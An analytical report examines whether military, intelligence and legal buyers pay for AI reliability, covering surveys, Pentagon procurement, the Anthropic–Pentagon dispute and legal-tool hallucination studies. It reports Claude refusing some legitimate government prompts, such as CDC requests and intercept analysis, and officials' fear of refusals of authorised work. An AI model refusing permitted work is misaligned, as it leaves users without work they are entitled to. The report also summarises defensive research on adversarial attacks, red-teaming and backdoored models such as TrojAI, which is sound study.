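The most useful result for a seller is that cadets changed their answers more often when they read that their adviser had "undergone extensive testing and training" than when they read that it was still being tested, 8.5% of the time against 4.6%. The label made almost no difference to the public. Kahn and colleagues take the cadets' response as a sign that they look for good reasons to trust a system, which is encouraging for developers who do a lot of testing. But the label had no connection with whether the advice was right, so the result also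 shows that future officers may reward a developer for merely claiming to have tested its product.

The comparison can't show that military training made the difference. The public took the test in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, after chatbots had become common. The cadets were also better at the task, getting 77% of the practice questions right. The public got 52%, about what they would have scored by guessing.

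Better training for users can partly replace better models, so an armed force that teaches its analysts to catch mistakes has less reason to pay a developer to prevent them. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) looks at accidents involving Tesla's Autopilot, airliners, and Army and Navy air defences. It concludes that over-reliance can lead even knowledgeable people into obvious errors, and that training, design and procedures can reduce this over-reliance.

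Reliability can also make people careless. Kahn and colleagues cite a review which found that people made more automation-bias errors with an aid that was always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. A reliable system also doesn't help if its users ignore it. In 1988 the combat system on the USS Vincennes correctly identified an Iranian airliner as civilian, but the crew rejected the identification and shot the aircraft down.

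### What practitioners and Claude users complain about

*AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 111 national security practitioners between April and July 2026, 87% of whom had worked for the US government. In written answers, many called current models unreliable and said that people must check their output. One complained that AI companies promise everything "but their models fail drastically" in national security work. About three-quarters of respondents rated testing and evaluation at least 4 out of 5 for preventing catastrophes, the highest score of any measure.

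About 32% of practitioners leaned towards safety over speed in AI development, 29% leaned towards speed and 38% chose a balance. About 62% put AI that accelerates decisions beyond commanders' control among their three main military concerns. Yet 59% said that slow responses were one of the biggest gaps in defending against AI threats, and one wrote, "We are fighting the war of 2023 still."

Only 10% wanted to prioritise general-purpose systems with high autonomy, which is roughly what the leading AI companies are trying to build. Narrow systems with high autonomy and general-purpose systems with low autonomy each had 28% support. Small majorities wanted firm bans on killing without human authorisation (56%) and on AI in mass surveillance (52%), the subjects of Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon. However, practitioners who want these bans in law may not want suppliers to enforce them.

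The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against the risks of advanced AI, supported the survey, and 85% of respondents dealt with AI's risks and opportunities in their jobs, so they may be more worried than typical officers or purchasing officials. Respondents divided 100 points of imaginary funding among six areas and gave the most, 22 points on average, to AI for software and cybersecurity. The other areas were technologies such as robotics and quantum computing. Making models more reliable was not an option, so the exercise can't show how much respondents would spend on it.

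Anthropic, which has a stake in the answer, ran a much larger survey. *What 81,000 people want from AI* covers interviews with 80,508 users of the Claude app in December 2025. Claude conducted the interviews and sorted the answers into categories. To find out what worried people, it asked whether AI could develop in ways that went against what they wanted or valued.

Unreliability was the most common worry, at 26.7%, ahead of jobs and the economy at 22.3%. Only 11.7% worried that AI was too restricted, slightly fewer than the 13.0% who feared malicious use. Respondents could raise several worries, and many who mentioned unreliability did. Still, false answers evidently worry more of Claude's users than excessive safeguards do.

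Anthropic sells Claude as dependable and would benefit if customers cared about dependability. But its own users complain most about unreliability, in AI generally and not only in Claude, which does not flatter the company. The sample also leaves out people who gave up on Claude because of its mistakes, and it provides little evidence about armies or intelligence agencies.

Lawyers' answers show why complaints about AI are weak evidence of what people will buy. Nearly half of the lawyers had run into unreliable AI themselves, yet they also reported the highest rate of real benefits from using AI to make decisions. They evidently found the models worth using despite the errors. They might well pay more for a model with fewer errors, but the survey had no question that made them choose between reliability and anything else.

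### When users can't see the errors

Customers can reward a developer for avoiding errors only if they notice that its models make fewer of them. Suppose the intelligence office from the earlier example uses its models' answers without checking them, loses 4 for each wrong one, notices only one wrong answer in five, and counts the rest as correct.

| Per 100 questions | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
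| Wrong answers | 10 | 1 |
| Wrong answers the office notices | 2 | 0.2 |
| Questions the model declines to answer | 0 | 19 |
| Value as the office sees it | 90 | 80 |
| Actual value | 50 | 76 |

The office would choose A, although B is worth 26 more. It sees all of B's abstentions but hardly any of A's mistakes. It would rank the models correctly only if it noticed more than about 42% of the wrong answers.

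If a model writes a program that doesn't run, the user knows within seconds. But if it invents a squadron while summarizing captured documents, the user may never find out. Even if the error causes an operation to fail months later, nobody may trace the failure back to the summary. Intelligence users are therefore among those who most need reliability but are least able to reward it by switching models.

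The independent evaluators that CNAS wants could expose such errors. But the practitioners whom Tkeshelashvili and colleagues surveyed repeatedly said that the government lacks the independent capacity to test the systems it buys, and that it relies on suppliers for expertise. Until that changes, developers can earn as much from a convincing claim of reliability as from actual reliability.

### The Pentagon's buying criteria

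Official documents are better evidence of demand than surveys because they contain instructions for purchasing staff. On 9 January, the Department of War (2026), as the administration calls the Department of Defense, sent its senior leaders a strategy that makes speed the priority. CNAS quotes this strategy as ranking the risk of delay above that of "imperfect alignment".

The strategy sets two "primary" criteria for choosing models. The first is that suppliers can deliver their latest models to the department within 30 days of public release. The second is "model objectivity", for which the department's digital and AI office had 90 days to devise tests. Contracts for AI services must also allow "any lawful use", so that a supplier's usage policy can't restrict lawful military work.

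The strategy discusses objectivity only as an absence of ideological "tuning", and a model can be free of ideology and still report a squadron that doesn't exist. The strategy also calls for "objectively truthful responses", so objectivity could in principle cover hallucination. If the tests counted invented facts, the Pentagon would be making truthfulness a condition of sale. Neither criterion mentions error rates, calibration or resistance to prompt injection.

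The strategy presents testing mainly as an obstacle. It lists "test and evaluation and certification" among the areas where leaders must remove "blockers", and creates a monthly board that can waive any requirement not set by statute. It also describes the leading models as "smarter and more robust every day". But Rabanser and colleagues found that agents' accuracy had improved much faster than their reliability, so buying the newest model may not be a good way to get reliability.

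The 30-day target also leaves little time to find out what has changed. Claude Opus 5.5 marked targets in satellite images so much more readily than Opus 4.5 that an air force could have learned almost nothing about the newer model from the older one's results.

The department has reasonable grounds for its approach. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues point out that the Pentagon has struggled for decades to turn promising prototypes into equipment that troops can use. The strategy calls for putting AI in operators' hands and collecting feedback "within days not years". Operators may well find problems that a laboratory would miss, and a force that waits for perfect testing could end up with obsolete models.

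But operators can report only the failures they notice. The department plans to base future funding mainly on measures of usage and "mission impact". Usage would favour model A in the example above, because it always gives an answer and most of its mistakes go unseen. Mission impact could favour B, if somebody traced the results of decisions back to the model's answers. The same problem applies to GenAI.mil, the portal through which the strategy aims to give three million military and civilian staff access to leading models. Growing use of the portal would show that staff find it convenient or helpful, but not how often the models mislead them.

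### Rules that demand accuracy

Other rules give the same government strong reasons to want reliable systems. The 2023 version of Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, requires realistic testing, including against opponents who adapt, and designs that reduce the chance and consequences of failure. Red teams and failure analysts offer something close to this. But the directive covers weapons, so it doesn't govern a chatbot that summarises reports. According to Tkeshelashvili and colleagues, a presidential memorandum in June 2026 told the Pentagon to rewrite the directive and to bring in leading models faster.

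Intelligence Community Directive 203, which the director of national intelligence reissued in 2015, requires intelligence analysts to describe the quality of their sources, explain how uncertain their judgements are, and separate evidence from assumptions. It also defines "likely" as a probability of 55–80% and "very likely" as 80–95%.

In effect, this standard requires calibration. An overconfident model makes it harder to meet. So does a model that cites real documents that don't support its claims, because the analyst has to open every source. The directive therefore gives analysts a practical reason to prefer models that hallucinate less and state their confidence accurately.

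But the directive governs the finished report, and an analyst with a poor model can still meet it by checking the model's answers more. The person who chooses the model may work in another office, one that doesn't pay for the analyst's time. An analyst at a military intelligence agency could receive a model that the Pentagon bought because it was new, then spend hours bringing its answers up to the intelligence community's standards.

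Congress could bring what buyers fund closer to what they say they want. The defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2026 provides for a standardised framework for assessing AI models. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues see the framework as part of the same push for speed, but it comes from a statute, so the Pentagon's new board shouldn't be able to waive it. If the framework measured wrong answers, abstentions and successful attacks separately, purchasing staff could compare models on the qualities that analysts need.

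### Research budgets

Governments also show what they want by paying for research. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, and IARPA, its counterpart for the intelligence agencies, have both funded work on problems that AI safety researchers study. Four programmes are especially relevant:

| Programme | Agency | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| GARD | DARPA | Adversarial inputs |
| SABER | DARPA | Attacks on AI in battlefield systems |
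| TrojAI | IARPA | Hidden triggers in trained models |
| BENGAL | IARPA | Errors and weaknesses in language models |

DARPA announced GARD in 2019 to develop defences that would work against more kinds of attack, because earlier defences often stopped one kind and failed against the next. GARD researchers released a public testbed, a library of attacks and defences, and a collection of over 1,000 photographs containing printed patterns that confuse image-recognition systems. Any developer can use these tools, which helps buyers but gives no single company a lasting advantage.

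SABER, which began in 2025, is closer to military use. It aims to build a red team that can attack AI-enabled ground vehicles and aircraft in realistic conditions. An armed force would be unlikely to pay for this if it thought ordinary progress would make such systems robust. SABER is also building a testing capability that the surveyed practitioners said the government lacked, though for vehicles and aircraft rather than chatbots.

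IARPA started TrojAI in 2019 to find models that somebody has secretly trained to misbehave. Such a model might read road signs correctly but mistake a stop sign for a speed limit sign when there is a yellow sticky note on it. Ordinary tests will miss this unless they happen to include the note. NIST, the US standards institute, ran public rounds to test whether researchers' detectors could tell tampered models from clean ones, starting with image classifiers and later adding language models. An agency that downloads an open model from an unknown source could use a good detector to check it for tampering.

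BENGAL deals directly with problems in language models, including hallucination, bias, leaks of sensitive information and sources that an opponent has poisoned. This is the clearest sign that intelligence agencies regard the errors discussed here as a problem worth public money. The government publishes total spending for its national intelligence programme but doesn't break it down by agency, so outsiders can't compare IARPA's spending on reliability with what the agencies spend on the models.

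The Pentagon's January strategy names seven flagship projects, including AI agents for battle management, faster conversion of technical intelligence into weapons, and GenAI.mil. None is mainly about testing or reliability, which suggests that the Pentagon is focused on other things, although the strategy also refers to classified initiatives.

These programmes show that parts of the government want solutions, but not that commercial safety research supplies them or that agencies would pay more for a model from a company that does such research. Public funding may even suggest that companies aren't supplying them, since a government has less reason to pay for research that the market already provides. BENGAL also looks for ways to work safely with flawed models. If it succeeds, an agency could get dependable results from a cheaper model and would have less reason to pay extra for a reliable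 one.

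## The Pentagon's adoption and removal of Claude

In early 2026 the Pentagon chose to give up Claude, which many of its staff liked, rather than accept two limits on how it could use the model. Court records and press interviews document the episode unusually well, but they deal mostly with contracts and law and contain very little about how often Claude was wrong.

### How Claude reached classified networks

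American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024 through Palantir's software and Amazon's cloud, and Claude Gov followed in March 2025. The fullest public account of this period is in Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), from one of the two lawsuits over Claude's removal. Much of that account rests on declarations from Anthropic that the government didn't dispute.

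The government vetted Anthropic for 18 months before granting it a Top Secret facility clearance. In June 2025 it cleared Claude for the most sensitive categories of unclassified data, and in July it signed the $200 million agreement. These approvals show that officials thought the company could protect secrets, but they aren't evidence that anyone had found Claude more truthful than its rivals.

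Anthropic had also loosened Claude's safeguards for the Pentagon. The commercial Claude has a monitor that can intervene when it detects harmful activity. Claude Gov's monitor could only give each prompt a risk score, not block it, and Anthropic couldn't see the scores. The usage policy allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Lin calls that policy "a purely contractual limit" because Anthropic couldn't enforce it technically or see what the Pentagon did with the model.

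Some government users did run into refusals. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the commercial model, which refused some of its prompts until Anthropic and its partners changed the set-up. PJ Media's *Claude's Ethical Limits Just Lost to Pentagon Procurement Law* (2026), a commentary sympathetic to the Pentagon, says the record in the other lawsuit describes refusals of requests involving threat assessments, classified documents and intercepted material about violence. Such refusals would limit the model's use to analysts, who have to read intercepts in which people discuss killing someone. The complaint is believable, given how many of the veterans' questions Claude refused in EdgeRunner's test, but neither the CDC account nor the commentary says how many requests were refused.

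### The dispute over two uses

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of the restrictions but kept the bans on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons.

In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) objected to the surveillance on principle and to fully autonomous weapons because current models aren't reliable enough. The government can legally buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI could combine them into a picture of anyone's life. He wrote that fully autonomous weapons might one day be critical to national defence, but that using current models in them would put soldiers and civilians at risk. He also said that Anthropic had offered to work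 with the Pentagon on making the systems more reliable, and that the Pentagon hadn't accepted. If so, the Pentagon passed up help with reliability, which is supposed to be the selling point of safety research, though only Anthropic's account of the offer is public.

In an email that January, Amodei told Emil Michael, the under secretary who oversees the Pentagon's research and engineering, that the proposed limits came from Anthropic's knowledge of its models' "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes". This makes failure analysis harder to sell, because customers pay to learn how a system fails so that they can work around the failures, and Anthropic used that knowledge to rule out a use altogether. The Pentagon could answer that its directive on autonomous weapons already requires realistic testing, and that deciding when a weapon is ready is its job.

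Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. By Anthropic's undisputed account, Hegseth said Claude had "exquisite capabilities" and the company's concerns were understandable, but that other suppliers had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the department. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree to supply Claude without the limits. If it refused, he would either label it a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to compel it. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February and pointed out that the first threat implied Claude was a danger and the second that it was essential.

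On the 27th President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products and gave the Pentagon and others six months to phase them out. Hegseth then announced the designation and said no military contractor could do business with the company. The formal determination is dated 3 March. The next morning Michael emailed Amodei about the draft contract, saying "I think we are very close here".

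The break was over contract terms, but officials also distrusted what Anthropic had trained into the model. In his memorandum supporting the designation, Michael warned of a "black box controlled by a hostile party" that might hide biases or backdoors. In court, the government said it feared that Anthropic would quietly alter a future model to reflect the company's "moral and policy judgments". Lin noted that signing the Pentagon's contract wouldn't have removed that fear.

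Anthropic openly trains values into Claude and publishes many of them in its constitution. Publication makes those values easier for a buyer to inspect, but a suspicious buyer may only notice that somebody else chose them. The government conceded to Lin that Claude was no riskier as a technology than any other black-box model, so its objection depended on how much it trusted Anthropic.

### The replacements

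OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the break. The agreement reportedly included a "safety layer", which Amodei dismissed as "safety theater" in a leaked memo to staff. He had just lost the customer to OpenAI, so his opinion deserves somewhat less weight.

On 5 March the Pentagon's chief information officer gave the department's components 180 days to remove Claude. By May the department had signed agreements with OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic is blacklisted by the Pentagon and being used by the NSA*. Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026) reports that in June the department was testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI as replacements on classified systems. ChatGPT and Grok joined Gemini on GenAI.mil on 31 August, according to Vincent's *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s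 enterprise genAI portal* (2026).

Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, reports that Michael said on 10 September that about 90% of the classified work had moved and the rest would follow by the end of the month. Maven, the Palantir platform that the military uses for intelligence analysis and targeting, had moved "months ago". The 180 days had run out on 1 September, so the department was a little late. Michael had good reason to describe the change as a success, because he had led the failed negotiations and written the case for the ban.

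He also said that relying on a single model had been a mistake regardless of what happened with Anthropic, because the leading developer changes every month or so. CNAS also recommends using more than one model, to guard against hidden flaws. Even the developer with the most reliable model now has to share the Pentagon's business with its rivals.

### The NSA kept a Claude model

At least one intelligence agency kept using Anthropic's technology after the designation. In April 2026 the National Security Agency, the Pentagon agency that intercepts communications and hacks foreign networks, was using Mythos Preview, a Claude model that is unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. TechRadar's *US security agency still using Mythos despite ban* cites Axios, whose sources said use was spreading within the department. At the time, the Pentagon was arguing in court that Anthropic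 was a security risk.

In June, according to TechSpot, the Financial Times reported that about six Anthropic engineers were working inside the NSA to help it use and customise Mythos. The NSA would neither confirm nor deny this. Later that month DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* that some of the agency had lost access to the model. Other parts presumably kept it, but whether any of them still had it in December is not publicly known.

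The NSA's use of Claude strongly suggests that the model was valuable, but does little to show that safety research was the reason. The agency reportedly wanted it for breaking into networks in countries such as China and Iran, which takes raw capability. A hacking team can also see whether an attack works, so it needs a calibrated model much less than an analyst does.

### Two lawsuits, two answers

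Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because the Pentagon had relied on two different laws.

| | San Francisco | Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Law | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
| Source of the risk | An "adversary" who may sabotage or subvert a system | "Any person" able to deny, disrupt or manipulate it |
| Ruling | 27 August: designation unlawful | 25 September: designation lawful, by 2 votes to 1 |
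| Latest step | Government's appeal against an earlier injunction on hold | Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case |

Lin found that the government had punished Anthropic for criticising it in public. She also found no evidence for the government's claim that the company could disable or change Claude during an operation. A deployed Claude model doesn't change, Anthropic can't access it, and any new version must pass the Pentagon's tests before use. By the time of the ruling, the government had dropped that claim and argued instead that a future model might contain something its testers would miss.

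The Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit refused in April to suspend the designation. It weighed the "relatively contained" financial harm to one company against interfering with military purchases during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In September it upheld the designation. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes Judge Gregory Katsas's finding that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" Anthropic might design Claude to refuse work the department considered authorised. The majority had no reason to doubt the company's intentions, but thought the law concerns a supplier's actions rather than its motives.

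Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She wrote that the law does not treat "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of ..." as a supply-chain risk, according to Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*.

Both rulings can stand because the laws define the risk differently. The rulings also emphasise different things that Anthropic does. Lin wrote about the usage policy, which is only a contract term. Katsas pointed to Anthropic's admission that it also builds safeguards into Claude itself to restrict its use. The two bans at the centre of the dispute were contractual.

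On 13 October, Anthropic asked for a rehearing, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The government opposed the request on 18 November because it saw no broadly significant legal question in the case (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). Two days later, Morse predicted that the full court would take the case, since it had reversed rulings favouring the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026). The court had announced no decision by early December. For now, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems and its contractors' military work, while the September ruling leaves other federal agencies free to use it.

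### What users said about the models

The best testimony for Claude comes from a March 2026 Reuters report, which Military Times carried. Pentagon staff, former officials and contractors said they didn't want to give Claude up because they thought it was better than the alternatives. Some were delaying the switch. One official said colleagues were using Excel to search large datasets by hand, a task Claude used to do. An IT contractor called Claude "the best" and complained that Grok often gave inconsistent answers to the same query.

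The remark about Grok is the only one in the report that is clearly about reliability, and it is one anonymous contractor's impression. Claude often changed its recommendations too in the study of nuclear advice by Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues. That study didn't include Grok, so it doesn't show whether Grok was worse.

Users can catch inconsistent answers by asking the same question twice, but they miss many invented facts, so even a large number of satisfied users would be weak evidence of how often Claude hallucinated.

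Anthropic told the court that, apart from the dispute over usage restrictions, its government customers had only praised Claude's performance. The government didn't rebut this in Lin's case, but the company was describing its own product in a lawsuit, and at least one customer had problems, since Claude refused prompts from the disease-control agency.

Michael gave the opposite account in September. He told reporters that Maven's users had seen newer versions of ChatGPT and liked them "a lot better" than Anthropic's model, and that they found Grok "way faster than both". He was relaying other people's opinions, without numbers, while defending a ban he had argued for. He named no mistake that ChatGPT avoided, and Grok's speed doesn't show that it is reliable. But he could hear from users across the department, whereas Reuters' sources were people willing to complain to a reporter.

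Both accounts could be true, because AI models change a lot in six months. The Pentagon was removing Claude, and deployed models don't update themselves, so Maven's users were probably comparing a new ChatGPT with an old Claude. OpenAI's models were also improving quickly on at least one measure of reliability, the hallucination rate on AA-Omniscience.

Another official told Vincent that they paid for Claude at home and did in 20 minutes what took four hours on government systems. The official blamed GenAI.mil for the difference, because it didn't let users build agents or connect a model to their inboxes. Claude would have had the same limits on GenAI.mil. If a platform can make that much difference, some of the praise for Claude in March may have been for the tools around it.

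### Other reasons to prefer Claude

Claude was the first model approved for classified military networks, so for a while some users had no other model to compare it with there, and people often prefer the system they learned on. The IT contractor's main complaint was that his colleagues "had finally gotten operators comfortable using AI" and would have to start over.

Claude was also part of Palantir's software. Two people familiar with Maven told Reuters that many of its prompts and workflows had been built with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and one said Palantir would have to rebuild parts of the platform. Prompts tuned for one model often work less well with another, which can make the new model look unreliable at first.

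Claude's coding ability is probably the simplest explanation for its appeal at the Pentagon. Pentagon developers used Claude Code widely and were frustrated to lose it. Kahn thought coding mattered most to Claude's business customers too. Some of this advantage may come from fewer invented functions or false reports of success. Safety research could plausibly reduce both errors, but most people would call that an improvement in capability.

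Joe Saunders, who runs the government contractor RunSafe Security, told Reuters that certifying a replacement for an existing system could take 12 to 18 months. According to Michael, Maven switched within about six months. Either the estimate was too high or the department hurried the certification, as its January strategy encouraged.

Reuters also reported that the military kept using Claude in the conflict with Iran after the ban, which one expert called "the clearest signal" of how much the Pentagon valued it. But a military at war will keep almost any working system until it has a replacement. Together, these explanations are enough to account for the reluctance in March without any advantage in reliability, though they don't rule out such an advantage.

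### The Pentagon's case for control

The Pentagon's strongest argument is that control is part of reliability, since even a highly accurate model is no use to a commander when it refuses a task. Thayer (2026) says in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty that arises when a critical supplier reserves control over lawful military uses. Thayer was writing for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supports the administration.

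The example of the intelligence office shows how strong this argument can be. When a wrong answer costs 4, the careful model B is worth 76 per 100 questions and the careless model A is worth 50. Suppose there is a chance q that the supplier's restrictions make B unusable, and that losing it in a crisis costs the office 1,000. B is then the better buy only if

76(1 − q) − 1,000q > 50

which means q must be below about 2.4%. If losing B cost nothing beyond the missing answers, the office could accept a q of up to 34%. A buyer that expects to need the model most in an emergency can sensibly give up a lot of accuracy for certainty of access.

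Michael had some grounds for worry. He said that at a meeting in December 2025 Anthropic's leaders had proposed that the Pentagon call the company in real time if it needed an exception to one of the bans. No commander would want to do that during an attack. He also said an Anthropic executive, talking to a software supplier, had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation. Before the designation, Amodei assured the department that the company had no objection to that use, and the record doesn't show what the executive's question was about.

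But on the evidence before Lin, the chance that Anthropic could switch off a deployed model was roughly zero. Claude's training could still lead it to refuse some requests, and the Pentagon could measure this by testing it on realistic requests before relying on it. The Pentagon could also have kept Claude for intelligence analysis and bought another model for work near the two uses Anthropic prohibited. Instead it banned Claude, which was more certain than a shutdown or refusals to interrupt the work of users who liked it. Lin found nothing in the record showing what milder measures the department had considered.

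### Testing the four links against the case

Claude Gov is limited evidence for the first link, that safety research produces techniques developers can use. Anthropic could adapt its safeguards to a military customer, and it evidently knew enough about Claude's failures to say where Claude shouldn't be used. Neither fact shows that a particular safety technique made Claude better at a military job.

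The Pentagon may hold the best evidence on the second link, that these techniques add reliability beyond general progress. According to Lin's order, the department and cloud providers tested each new Claude model before approving it, using prompts that imitated real work and comparing its behaviour with model baselines and human responses. Those results aren't public. Hegseth didn't call the models unsafe or insecure at the February meeting, and the government's case before Lin rested on trust rather than bad test results. A government looking for reasons to exclude Claude would probably have used bad results if it had them. That suggests Claude was good enough, but not that it was more reliable than its rivals or that safety research was the cause.

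The Pentagon gave up a model its own secretary had praised to avoid two limits that, as far as Anthropic knew, had never held up the Pentagon's work. How much this shows about the third link, what buyers value, depends on which court read the motive correctly. If Lin is right that officials wanted to make an example of a critic, the removal was a punishment and is weak evidence of how much the Pentagon values reliability. If the D.C. Circuit is right that the exclusion followed from Anthropic's refusal of contract terms, the Pentagon put freedom from limits ahead of whatever advantages Claude had.

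The Pentagon didn't turn against safety research itself, though. OpenAI and Google both do a great deal of it, and the public record contains no objection to efforts to reduce Claude's hallucinations or make it resist prompt injection. Many of the department's staff would have accepted the two bans to keep Claude, but its leaders had different priorities and made the decision.

Anthropic's lead at the Pentagon lasted less than two years, which weakens the case for the fourth link, that the developer keeps its advantage. An order ended the lead, but Michael's account of Maven suggests that competition might have ended it anyway. The company told Lin's court that the full ban could cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars, far more than the $200 million agreement was worth. It had a strong incentive to give a high estimate, and Lin's injunction blocked the broadest measures within a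 month.

Seventeen former national security officials warned the D.C. Circuit that other developers would learn to avoid safeguards, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*. They argued that no company can keep a promise to develop its products safely if "any safeguard DOD dislikes" can lead to a designation. The danger is real for usage policies and trained refusals, but smaller for work on hallucination or hostile documents, which a developer can continue while agreeing to all lawful uses. A rival that did both could sell the Pentagon the reliability that Anthropic advertises, without the conditions that led the Pentagon to drop Anthropic.

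## Civilian markets where errors are costly

Courts publish their complaints about invented citations, so law has a better public record of AI errors than intelligence work does. Lawyers can also choose between competing products, and they have strong reasons to avoid false answers. If buyers outside government reward measured reliability, the market for legal research tools should show evidence of it.

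### Legal tools sold as free of hallucination

In 2023 and 2024 the two dominant legal research companies marketed their AI tools as a solution to hallucination. LexisNexis advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations", and an executive at Thomson Reuters, which owns Westlaw, said its method cut hallucinations "to nearly zero". The method, *retrieval-augmented generation*, searches a database of cases and statutes and gives the results to a language model, which uses them to write an answer.

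Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024), in *Hallucination-Free?*, put 202 questions to three of the companies' products between March and May 2024. They registered the questions in advance, so they couldn't pick the ones that made the products look bad. Some questions were about settled law, others about recent changes, and 22 contained a false premise. The researchers graded the answers by hand, counting an answer as a hallucination if it contained a false statement or cited a source that didn't support its claim, and as incomplete if it was a refusal or gave no sources.

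| Product | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% |
| Ask Practical Law AI (Thomson Reuters) | 20% | 62% | about 17% |

*How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025) reports that GPT-4 hallucinated on 43% of the questions without a database. Retrieval therefore seems to have helped, though the comparison puts GPT-4 at a slight disadvantage because the researchers told it not to hedge.

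LexisNexis's claim was true only in the sense that its links led to real documents. When the researchers asked for notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who is fictional, Lexis+ AI linked to a real case that another judge had decided. A lawyer could easily miss this kind of error because the link works. LexisNexis later said that it had promised "not perfection", but linked citations free of hallucination. Westlaw's tool produced an answer in which Nebraska's highest court had reversed the US Supreme Court on a question of federal law, which a state court cannot do.

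Ask Practical Law AI hallucinated about as often as Lexis+ AI but gave less than a third as many accurate answers. When an unanswered question is worth nothing and nobody checks the answers, as in the intelligence office example, Lexis+ AI is worth using if a false answer does less than about 3.8 times as much harm as an accurate one does good. The limit is about 1.3 for Westlaw's tool and 1.2 for Ask Practical Law AI. The harm from a false statement in a court filing is probably above all three limits, so lawyers had to check the answers from all three tools.

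These rates are out of date. LLRX's *"Hallucinations" by West & Lexis AI?* notes that the study came before LexisNexis's Protégé and Westlaw's CoCounsel, both released in 2025. *From Process to Evidence* (2026) finds that legal AI products change faster than researchers evaluate them, so each study describes only the versions it tested.

Vals AI ran a newer test in October 2025, with 210 research questions. Three smaller companies' legal products and ChatGPT each got between 79% and 81% right, and lawyers working without AI got 71%, according to LawNext's *Vals AI's Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers* (2025). Thomson Reuters and LexisNexis didn't take part. A third large company, vLex, agreed to take part but withdrew before publication, saying the test wasn't designed for products like its own. The market leaders' absence suggests that law firms don't insist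 on independent error rates before buying.

### Where legal reliability comes from

A legal tool's reliability depends on its search software as well as its language model. Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli (2026), in *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?*, combined two search methods with four models and asked about European data protection law and Luxembourg's civil law. The share of answers with at least one unsupported claim ranged from 8% to 48%:

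| Model and search method | Data protection law | Civil law |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, matching keywords | 20% | 8% |
| GPT-5, matching meaning | 36% | 22% |
| GPT-4, matching meaning | 20% | 10% |

Changing the search method roughly halved GPT-5's rate of unsupported claims, and the much older GPT-4 nearly matched GPT-5's best results. GPT-5 wrote longer answers, which gave it more chances to make a mistake. Still, a law firm could evidently remove many unsupported claims by changing its search software, without paying a developer for a safer model.

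Newer models haven't always invented fewer cases. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, asked eight generations of ChatGPT models to draft legal documents, then checked over 8,000 citations. The share that were made up or had the wrong case name fell from about 25% with early models to 1.23% with a mid-2024 version of GPT-4o, then rose to 6.57% with GPT-5.1 in late 2025. Newer models also cited more cases per document, including less famous ones, which are harder to check.

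In September 2026, a company called TypeSafe released Jev, a *decision model* designed around calibration. Jev is built on a language model, but instead of writing text it gives a probability for each of several options, and TypeSafe trains it to make those probabilities match outcomes. According to *Commit or Abstain?* (Demir, 2026), 2,170 public software projects were using it by the end of the month. This is a good sign of demand for calibrated answers, although users may care more that Jev is fast and cheap.

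Demir tested whether such models notice when the right legal authority is missing. Each question quoted a court opinion and offered five descriptions of what a cited case had decided, plus "none of these". In 1,670 of the 5,314 questions, Demir replaced the correct description with a similar one from another case. On those questions, six ordinary language models picked a wrong description between 38% and 86% of the time, with Claude Haiku 5.5 at 81%. Jev did so 30% of the time, but it also abstained on 26% of the questions that had a correct description. Most of the language models were small, and all ran with little or no reasoning, so the leading models might do better.

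Combining two models nearly halved the number of wrong citations. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash alone gave 18.4 per 100 questions, and this fell to 9.4 when Demir accepted its answer only if a decision model from Perplexity agreed. The number of correct answers hardly changed, and the second model added about 1% to the cost, but the number of questions sent to a person unnecessarily rose from 3.0 to 12.7. The trade-off is worthwhile if a wrong citation is more than about 1.1 times as bad as an unnecessary look-up, and for a lawyer it is surely far worse.

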